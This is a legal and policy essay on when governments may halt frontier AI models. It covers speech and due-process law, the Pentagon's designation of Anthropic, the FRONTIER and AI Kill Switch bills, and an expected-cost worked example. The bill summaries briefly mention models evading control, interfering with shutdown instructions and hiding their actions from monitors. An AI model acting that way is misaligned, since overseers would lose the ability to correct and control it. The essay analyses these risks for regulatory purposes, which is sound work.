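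Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a developer does not know what its model will say and so is not expressing anything through a particular answer. He also worries that full speech protection would make it almost impossible to regulate dangerous models. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled.

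Weights seem to have the weakest claim to protection because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation of anything, whereas other cryptographers could read Bernstein's code to learn how his method worked. A researcher who publishes weights might answer that other researchers learn a lot by examining them.

The reason for an order may matter more than whether it restricts speech. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law without deciding whether it restricted the company's speech. The Court assumed that it did and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and not to burden substantially more speech than necessary. A court would probably apply the same test to an order against a model that breaks into computers. The government would have a good chance of winning if the order restricted only the hacking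 functions, but a worse one if it shut down the whole model, including its help with essays and tax returns. An order to block explanations of how to grow a dangerous virus would be harder to classify, because it targets what the model tells people. Halting a model because officials disliked its political answers would be censorship on almost any view.

If models count as speech, Congress would face a further problem in requiring government approval before every release. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a refusal, and bear the burden of proof. A licensing agency that delayed a release for months while it designed better tests would probably violate the requirement to decide quickly.

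### When can the state act first and hear the company later?

American law has long let officials act to protect public health before holding a hearing. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), officials had seized shipments of a food supplement called Nutrilite 11 times without one. They thought a booklet sold with the supplement misled buyers about what it could cure, though nobody claimed it was poisonous. The Supreme Court accepted the seizures because the company would get a full hearing in court afterwards, even though its business might suffer badly in the meantime.

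*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) provides the modern test. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits before holding a hearing, and the Court ruled that a hearing afterwards was enough. Judges consider what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake and how much a better procedure would help, and what the government would lose by waiting.

For a frontier model, the answers to those questions give each side some support. A halt costs the developer and its customers a great deal. The risk of a mistake is high when officials have had only a day to test a jailbreak, and the developer can often point out an error within hours, for instance by running the same prompts on weaker models. But if attackers could use the flaw within days, waiting might defeat the purpose of the order. The sensible result is an immediate but short suspension, with written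 reasons and a hearing within days. Congress created a similar system for coal mines. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must stop the mining at once, and the company can ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The Supreme Court upheld that system in 1981.

The government must give a company a chance to respond even when it acts on national security grounds. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's decision to label Hesai, a maker of car sensors, a "Chinese military company". It held that unless the government shows a particular need for urgency, it must notify the company first, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided part of Anthropic's case, summarises the ruling. The D.C. Circuit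 had already held in 2014 that a Chinese-owned company forced to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon was entitled to see the unclassified evidence. On that reasoning, a developer should get at least a summary of the test results behind a halt.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to be heard before an EU body takes a measure that would harm them, but the Court of Justice allows exceptions. The EU can impose an initial freeze on a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because otherwise the group would move the money. It must hear the group before renewing the freeze, as the Court ruled in 2011 in a case about an Iranian opposition group. Warning an AI developer carries no comparable risk in most cases, so the Commission would usually need real urgency to justify acting before a hearing. If it wrongly skipped the hearing, a court would annul the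 decision where a hearing could have changed the outcome. A developer with test results the Commission never saw could show this without much difficulty.

### How uncertain can the danger be?

EU law has a developed answer, which comes from a court case about antibiotics in animal feed. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's member states, banned four antibiotics that farmers used to make animals grow faster. Pfizer was the only maker of one of them, virginiamycin. The Council feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. Nobody had proved that this was happening, and the EU's own scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin was not an immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the concern had started. Pfizer challenged the ban in court and lost in 2002.

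In *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99), the court now called the General Court held that the precautionary principle lets authorities act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. They cannot act on conjecture without scientific support, or insist on zero risk, because nothing would pass. They must first get as thorough a scientific assessment from independent experts as the circumstances allow. Politicians then decide how much risk the public should accept, and can depart from the experts' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific weight. The Council could depart from its scientific committee's conclusion partly because Danish researchers had shown antibiotic resistance passing between bacteria in live rats, although the committee doubted how far this finding applied to people.

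AISI's supply-chain tests of GPT-6 Astra somewhat resemble the rat study, because the attacks were simulated and nobody knows how often the model would carry them out in real use. Under *Pfizer*, the results are probably enough to justify some precaution. Without any tests, it would probably not be enough to argue that a new model is larger than the last one and that larger models might be dangerous. No EU court is known to have applied the precautionary principle to AI, but the principle already covers health and consumer safety, and the AI Act protects both.

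Even when a risk is real, the measure taken against it must be proportionate. It has to help with the problem, go no further than necessary and not do more harm than good. In Pfizer's case the court accepted a complete ban because milder steps would not have stopped resistance from spreading while they took effect.

The Commission would also have to assess the consequences of halting a model. In *BASF Agro* (T-584/13), in 2018, the General Court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on the pesticide fipronil, which were meant to protect bees, because the Commission had not compared the consequences of restricting the pesticide with those of doing nothing. The Commission would make the same mistake if it withdrew a frontier model without considering the effects on the hospitals and companies using it.

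American law has no general precautionary principle. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges ask whether an agency's decision was arbitrary, and since 1983 the Supreme Court has told them to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency with statutory power over models could therefore probably act on uncertain evidence if it explained its reasons.

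### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The decision concerned government procurement, and the public could keep using Claude throughout. The Pentagon thought Anthropic restricted its model too much, which is nearly the opposite of a safety regulator's complaint.

The military had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to label it a risk or to compel it to supply the model under the Defense Production Act, a law for goods the country needs.

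Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth made formal designations under two procurement laws, section 3252 of the defence code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

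On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation of Anthropic and the public orders. Her decision, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, found that these measures were likely unlawful and that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war.

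The final rulings came within a month of each other.

| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The section 3252 designation and the orders by Trump and Hegseth | The FASCSA designation |
| Did the law require hostile intent? | Yes, because it refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | No, because it also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product |
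| Could the hearing come afterwards? | No, since the government had shown no urgency | Yes, since the government had a legitimate need to act quickly |
| Why did the government act? | Largely because Anthropic criticised it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation cancelled, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

The different statutes explain part of the disagreement. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals court accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that FASCSA does not require one. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, and the majority counted that as manipulating it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage. Her reading seems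 more natural. On the majority's view, the government could probably call any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying a supply-chain risk.

The retaliation claim required both courts to decide why the government had acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument from the timeline, which was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it contracts, and that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused its term. Lin relied instead on the four-page memo behind the designation, which said that Anthropic's risk had risen to the level of a supply-chain risk mainly because of how the company behaved in negotiations and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

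The majority's timeline is a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government admitted that this second order had no basis in statute. Lin reviewed that order and the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower one, so both courts may have been right about the motive for the order each reviewed.

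They also differed on how far to trust the government about national security. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not contest this. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a threat. She accepted that the government deserves deference here, but found no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

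The D.C. Circuit required less, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. It worried that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the best case for this approach. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that national security cannot end judicial review, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

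For regulators, the most important disagreement may be over whether a model's opacity can justify restricting it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May. She and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that an unpredictable model from a supplier the Pentagon did not trust could justify the label. In July, government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin answered that this is true of every frontier model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black box, so its opacity could not explain why only Anthropic received the label.

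Lin's point would be stronger against a safety halt. A buyer can reject a product because it does not trust the seller, and Lin said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. A regulator that stops everyone else from using a model needs a better reason than distrust. If its only evidence is that it cannot see inside the model, it should be able to explain why competitors' models can stay on sale.

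After the two rulings, only the FASCSA designation still binds Anthropic. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat that order as still in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary before all its active judges. Anthropic argues that the ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents on due process, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In its petition, it also says the majority excused the missing notice because a hearing "would not have affected" the decision. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Hesai ruling a month earlier, and under it the right to a hearing would give little protection against an official who has already decided.

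The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict over hearings give the other judges good reasons to rehear the case.

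## How much proof should a halt require?

A halt should require less proof when the possible harm is very large, and more when a milder measure would prevent most of it. The four main proposals before American lawmakers in late 2026 mostly set one fixed trigger instead. They are two U.S. House bills, a draft by Anthropic, and a set of recommendations from California's government, and none had become law by the end of November.

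### What would each proposal allow?

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, internal use or public release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with four other members. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping with certain weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

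The secretary would act in two stages, starting with a provisional order that needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the Commerce Department must hold and decide within 30 days. At the hearing, the secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. After that, the secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, and each renewal requires a new written finding.

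The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal procurement rules, which use the same phrase for suspending a contractor, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. If judges borrowed that meaning, the standard would be lower than "more likely than not".

Under the bill, a developer could normally go to court only after a final order. An order as short as the government's suspension of Fable 5, which lasted less than three weeks, could begin and end without a judge reviewing it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the Act, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A claim that officials misused a valid power to punish a critic, like the one Anthropic won before Judge Lin, might not fit that exception.

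The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026 by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let officials act only after something had gone wrong. The homeland security secretary, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident is covered if, for example, a model's unintended conduct kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Other covered incidents may harm nobody, as when a model interferes with a shutdown instruction or hides its actions from a monitoring system. The secretary would only have to establish what the model did, which is usually easier than predicting what it will do.

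The secretary could then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending particular accounts to shutting the model down. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered it, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the request for reconsideration would count as denied. The bill sets no end date for an order.

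Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not cover that attack. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

Politico obtained Anthropic's draft bill in October. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays Politico's report, the bill's thresholds for deaths and damage are much the same as the FRONTIER Act's. But the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, even if its own officials had concluded that the danger was imminent. No other federal agency could halt the model on its own.

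Anthropic called the policies in its draft AI bill "sensible", according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The company has an interest in the rules because they would bind it. It also has a fair reason to want a judge involved, since the government stopped two of its models in June without explaining why. Safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and argued that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company has promised to revise the draft.

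The delay may matter less than the critics fear, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The standard of proof Commerce would have to meet matters more, and it is missing from press accounts of the draft. A judge could act the same day if reasonable suspicion were enough, but Commerce would probably lose almost every time if it had to show that a disaster was more likely than not.

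California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The governor's summary does not define an emergency. Under the recommendations, companies would have to prepare shutdown procedures and have them verified. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law.

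| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | California's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | The state |
| Trigger | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A covered incident has occurred | Foreseeable and imminent danger of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "An emergency" |
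| Evidence required | Preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" and a written finding | Secretary's determination, with no stated standard | Not reported | Not given in the governor's summary |
| When a judge acts | After a final order | After the order | Before any suspension | Not given |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No end date | Not reported | Not given |
| Lesser measures | Allowed, on the same trigger | Allowed, and the order must be proportionate | Not reported | Caps on recursive self-improvement |

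### Who else could still stop a model?

Problems with the government's existing powers are a large part of the case for a new one. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it a serious problem that officials can use legally doubtful powers that weren't designed for frontier AI, without giving the company due process. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

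Officials might avoid this by giving a different reason. A commerce secretary who wanted to repeat the June order could say it was about foreign spies, not a catastrophe. A court would then have to determine the real reason, and two courts have already disagreed about that in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

The clause might also discourage agencies from issuing warnings. It covers any federal action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model's deployment because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an agency publicly urged hospitals to stop using a model and they did, the developer could argue that the agency had broken the Act. Congress could easily prevent this by exempting accurate warnings.

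The sharpest dispute is about preemption, or federal law overriding state law. It began with the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. The draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies develop models. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that it turned the states' floor "into a federal ceiling" (quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also opposed preemption, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, replied that fifty different state laws would make the country fall behind China. Two technology trade associations also supported the draft.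 Lieu and his fellow leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

The July bill is narrower. It stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill targets. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, describes it as mainly about making developers' work visible, with the emergency power as a "big stick".

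None of the three areas clearly includes emergency shutdowns, so California might keep the power its report recommends. But it would lose audits and incident reports, and without them it would be much less likely to know when to stop a model. Carson's objection to the draft is therefore still a good one against the July text, even though the July text overrides fewer laws.

Trahan revised her outline on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that the new version would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that it would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and no bill text had followed by 26 November. Neither news report mentions any change to the emergency power.

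In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January must start again, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Lieu wants his kill switch bill passed before then. He is also drafting a testing and auditing bill that would leave states free to go further, and as the new chair of the House Democratic caucus he will be well placed to promote it. A federal ceiling on state law therefore looks much less likely than it did in July. Senate majority leader John Thune has drafted a separate bill on catastrophic AI risks with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

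### An invented example

Suppose a regulator suspects that a model would help attackers damage a regional power grid. If the danger is real, the harm will be $1 billion, about the FRONTIER Act's property threshold. The probability that the danger is real is p. The numbers in this example are invented.

The expected cost of each response is the harm it would fail to prevent, multiplied by p, plus the cost of the response itself.

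| Response | Share of the harm prevented | Cost of the response ($m) | Expected total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | None | 0 | 1,000p |
| Warning | 30% | 6 | 700p + 6 |
| Partial restriction | 70% | 30 | 300p + 30 |
| Halt | 90% | 120 | 100p + 120 |

The regulator should choose the response with the lowest total. To find where one response overtakes another, set their costs equal:

- No action and a warning cost the same when 1,000p = 700p + 6. Then 300p = 6, so p = 2%.
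- A warning and a partial restriction cost the same when 700p + 6 = 300p + 30. Then 400p = 24, so p = 6%.
- A partial restriction and a halt cost the same when 300p + 30 = 100p + 120. Then 200p = 90, so p = 45%.

The regulator should therefore do nothing when the probability is below 2%, warn people when it is between 2% and 6%, restrict the model when it is between 6% and 45%, and halt it above 45%. The table gives each response's total at one probability in each range, with the lowest in bold.

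| Probability | No action | Warning | Partial restriction | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **$10m** | $13m | $33m | $121m |
| 4% | $40m | **$34m** | $42m | $124m |
| 20% | $200m | $146m | **$90m** | $140m |
| 60% | $600m | $426m | $210m | **$180m** |

A halt is better than doing nothing at any probability above about 13%, so it is better at 20%. But an official who compared only those two options would stop the model far too readily, because a partial restriction would prevent most of the same harm with a quarter of the losses.

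If the harm were $100,000 million and the responses cost the same as before, a partial restriction would leave an expected harm of 30,000p and a halt would leave 10,000p. Their total costs are equal when 30,000p + 30 = 10,000p + 120, which gives p = 0.45%. The harm is a hundred times larger, so the required probability is a hundred times smaller. The other switching points fall in the same way, to 0.02% and 0.06%.

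No single standard of proof can suit both cases, because "more likely than not" is about right for a halt in the first and more than a hundred times too demanding in the second.

### Why the real decision is harder

Nobody knows p for a frontier model. Suppose the regulator can say only that it lies between 1% and 50%. With the smaller harm, each of the four responses is cheapest somewhere in that range, but the regulator can still compare how much more each might cost than the best one. A halt could cost $111 million more if p is 1%, and doing nothing could cost $330 million more if p is 50%. A partial restriction would cost at most $23 million more than the best response anywhere in the range, so it is a good choice when the evidence is this poor.

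With the larger harm, a halt is best across the whole range of p, so the regulator does not need a better estimate of it. Working out how bad the harm could be may then be more useful than arguing about its probability.

That also makes the method easy to misuse. Anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify a halt on almost no evidence. At a harm of $100 trillion, the switching point is below one in 200,000, and no developer could show that its model is safer than that. The EU's rule against acting on conjecture is a sensible limit. A regulator should have to explain how the model would cause such a harm, and cite a test or incident that supports at least one step of the explanation, before it includes the harm in its calculation.

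The example also treats a dollar of lost sales and a dollar of damage as equal, although some losses are permanent. Anthropic could put Fable 5 back on sale after 18 days, but nobody can undo deaths or take back what an attacker has learned about building a weapon. Permanent harm is a reason to halt a model at a somewhat lower probability than the formulas give. Permanence can also count against a halt, since a small developer might go bankrupt during one.

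Officials may also abuse a power to halt models, for example to punish a company that criticised them. Suppose the risk of abuse adds $40 million to the expected cost of a halt. The switching point then rises from 45% to 65% for the smaller harm, but only from 0.45% to 0.65% for the larger one. So the risk of abuse is a strong argument against halting models over moderate dangers. For the worst dangers, it is a better argument for requiring officials to give written reasons and face quick court review than for raising the threshold.

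If people have already downloaded the model's weights, a halt prevents much less harm. Suppose it prevents 20% of the harm instead of 90%, while a warning still prevents 30% because power companies can protect themselves against every copy. The halt then costs 800p + 120 and the warning costs 700p + 6, so the warning is better at any probability. The same can happen if competitors sell models with the same dangerous ability, so regulators should test other models before halting one.

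Finally, the regulator may be able to wait and learn more. Suppose p is 20% and a one-week test would settle whether the danger is real, though no existing test is that good. If the danger is real, there is a 10% chance that it strikes during that week. If it hasn't struck by then, the regulator halts the model. For the smaller harm, waiting costs about $60 million on average and restricting the model at once costs $90 million, so the regulator should run the test first. For the larger harm, waiting costs about $3,800 million and an immediate halt costs $2,120 million, so the regulator should halt the model and then run the test.

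### Is "imminent" the right trigger?

Requiring imminent danger makes most sense as a condition for acting before a test or a hearing. The regulator loses little by spending a month on evidence if an attack is a year away, but if the attack could happen tomorrow, waiting for evidence may mean halting the deployment too late to prevent it.

Imminence makes less sense as a condition for acting at all. In the example, a 1% chance of the larger harm justifies a halt, but few officials would feel able to tell a judge that such an unlikely harm was imminent. Some dangers may also not look imminent until it is too late to stop them. Over many months, a developer might let its models do more and more of the work of building their successors, with no obvious point at which the risk became urgent. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would let the state act earlier in such a case.

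The FRONTIER Act's test may be less strict than the word "imminent" suggests. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or close, but the disaster could still be far off. A dangerous ability that a model already has could arguably qualify even if nobody has tried to use it. The word "material" probably excludes very remote risks, but the bill doesn't specify a probability. Congress should decide which reading it wants, because otherwise the first developer to receive an order will ask a court to decide.

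The FRONTIER Act also uses the same trigger for a halt and for a partial restriction. Suppose the grid attack in the example would cause only $500 million of damage and seriously injure nobody. A partial restriction would then be best at probabilities from 12% to 90%, and a halt only above 90%. The bill would allow neither, because the harm is below $1 billion. Congress could fix this by setting a lower threshold for restrictions that leave most users unaffected.

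Lieu's bill avoids relying on predictions by requiring an incident before the secretary can order a shutdown. This works well if the first incident is a warning sign, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor, but badly if it is the disaster itself. The secretary would have to consider making developers build milder controls, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version, for use when there is evidence of a "credible risk". But the secretary could not order a developer to use those controls before an incident. The bill would be better if it let the secretary order the milder controls on a credible risk and kept the incident requirement for a full shutdown. Counting incidents that begin in a test but reach computers outside it would also improve the bill.

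### Should the developer have to prove that its model is safe?

The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the secretary. Some people would prefer to put it on the companies. A California ballot proposal, summarised by the California Legislative Analyst's Office, would set up a commission to review AI companies' protection plans and grant or revoke certificates every year. Companies would have to notify the commission before expanding what their AI can do, and the commission could delay the expansion in limited circumstances. American drug companies already bear this kind of burden, since they must show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it.

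The best argument for reversing the burden of proof is that developers have most of the evidence. If a regulator must prove danger, a developer can gain by not running a test whose result might look bad. Requiring the developer to prove safety gives it a reason to run the test, because missing evidence then counts against it.

A developer may be unable to prove safety even when its model is safe. A drug trial measures particular effects on particular patients, whereas a frontier model can do millions of things and may recognise a test. The commission would approve nothing if it demanded real proof, but certification might mean very little if it accepted whatever evidence developers could produce. Large companies could also pay for the tests much more easily than small ones. An American law that required a certificate before every release could conflict with the Supreme Court's rules on licensing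 speech.

The burden of proof can differ between measures. Suppose the best estimate of the probability in the first example is 20%. If the regulator must justify a halt and the developer must justify unrestricted release, both fail, because a halt requires a probability above 45% and unrestricted release requires one below 6%. The result is a partial restriction, which has the lowest expected loss at 20%. The regulator should first have to give a specific reason for concern. Otherwise it could restrict any model by asking its developer an unanswerable question.

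Amazon's report on Fable 5 would have been a good enough reason to impose a restriction. Anthropic could then have had, say, a week to rebut the report in front of testers it had not chosen. If Anthropic refused, the restriction would have continued.

The FRONTIER Act would also make it easier for the government to get evidence, without changing the burden of proof. The largest developers would each have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation that could see their unredacted records at any time. If the organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The organisation would consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The secretary could halt the model without considering its benefits, but should be required to weigh them too.

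### Should a halt expire automatically?

Automatic expiry is the best feature of the FRONTIER Act. Officials will often have weak evidence on the first day, and a deadline gives them a reason to improve it. Suppose a regulator halts a model at an estimated 50% risk, and two weeks of tests bring the estimate down to 5%. In the first example, a warning would then be the best response. Under Lieu's bill, the halt would continue until the secretary or a court ended it. Officials have little to gain by reopening the question, and whoever lifts a halt takes the blame if something then goes wrong.

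A deadline can also help a developer that has something to hide. The developer could respond slowly, give testers poor access and wait for the order to lapse. The FRONTIER Act makes this more tempting, because the secretary generally cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the department takes the full 30 days to decide, the department has only five days left to issue a final order. Congress should pause the deadline whenever a developer withholds evidence.

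The permitted periods are long by industry standards. A provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model off the market for about four and a half months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra, so a temporary order could easily cover the whole period in which a model would have been its developer's best product. But the bill also lets the developer ask the secretary to lift an order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days.

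If the evidence is still unclear when a halt expires, the order could turn into a partial restriction instead of putting the model straight back on general sale. For example, it could limit the model's hacking functions to vetted customers. That would suit the first example, where a partial restriction is best anywhere from 6% to 45%. A regulator that wanted to continue the full halt would have to justify it again, preferably to a judge.

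### Should the regulator always choose the least restrictive measure?

In the first example, choosing the mildest measure that deals with most of the danger works well. A partial restriction prevents 70% of the harm for $30 million, and the halt costs another $90 million to prevent a further 20%. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary limit an order to particular people, uses or channels of access, but does not expressly require the secretary to start with the narrowest order. Once an order is in place, the secretary must lift any part that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, which comes close to requiring the narrowest order at that stage.

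The same rule can give the wrong answer when the harm is much larger. If the harm is $100 billion and its probability is 1%, a partial restriction costs $330 million in total and a halt costs $220 million. The restriction is milder and prevents 70% of the harm, but the remaining 30% makes it more expensive than the halt. A court reviewing the halt should therefore ask how much danger the milder measure would have left. The developer should have to show more than that a milder measure existed and would have helped.

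Regulators also need to be able to check that the milder measure works. If a developer promises to keep a model's hacking functions from everyone except approved companies, somebody has to test the filter and look for customers using false names. If the regulator lacks the access to do this, the 70% in the example is only the developer's estimate. If the restriction actually prevents only 40% of the smaller harm, its cost becomes 600p + 30, and a halt becomes the better choice once p exceeds 18% instead of 45%. A developer that wants to avoid a halt therefore has good reason to give the regulator access.

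## What is left to public and historical judgement?

Even when a law sets the standard of proof well, officials will sometimes have to act before anyone can establish the facts. Voters, legislators and historians judge the decision afterwards. The best-known argument for relying on them is Justice Robert Jackson's 1944 dissent, written when the US Supreme Court approved the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The country repudiated the removal and paid the survivors, but that took more than forty years and depended on a few surviving documents. Courts can control an AI developer far more easily than an army at war, so there is less reason to leave a developer's conduct to history.

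### What did Jackson argue?

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt allowed military commanders to exclude anyone from areas they chose. General John DeWitt, who commanded the West Coast, ordered out everyone of Japanese ancestry, and the government confined most of them in camps. A federal court convicted Fred Korematsu, an American citizen born in California, for staying. In *Korematsu v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1944) upheld his conviction six to three.

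Jackson objected first to the crime itself. Korematsu had merely stayed near his birthplace, which was illegal only because of who his parents were. Jackson thought guilt is personal and nobody can inherit it.

Jackson then considered DeWitt's claim that the removal was a military necessity. No court had taken evidence on that question, so the judges had only the general's own "unsworn, self-serving statement", on which nobody had cross-examined him. He thought courts would always be in this position, because commanders act on secret information and on assumptions they cannot prove. He could not say whether the orders were reasonable.

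The majority responded to the same ignorance by deferring to the Army. Jackson would have left DeWitt's troops alone but reversed Korematsu's conviction, because he thought a civil court should not enforce an unconstitutional order even if it made military sense.

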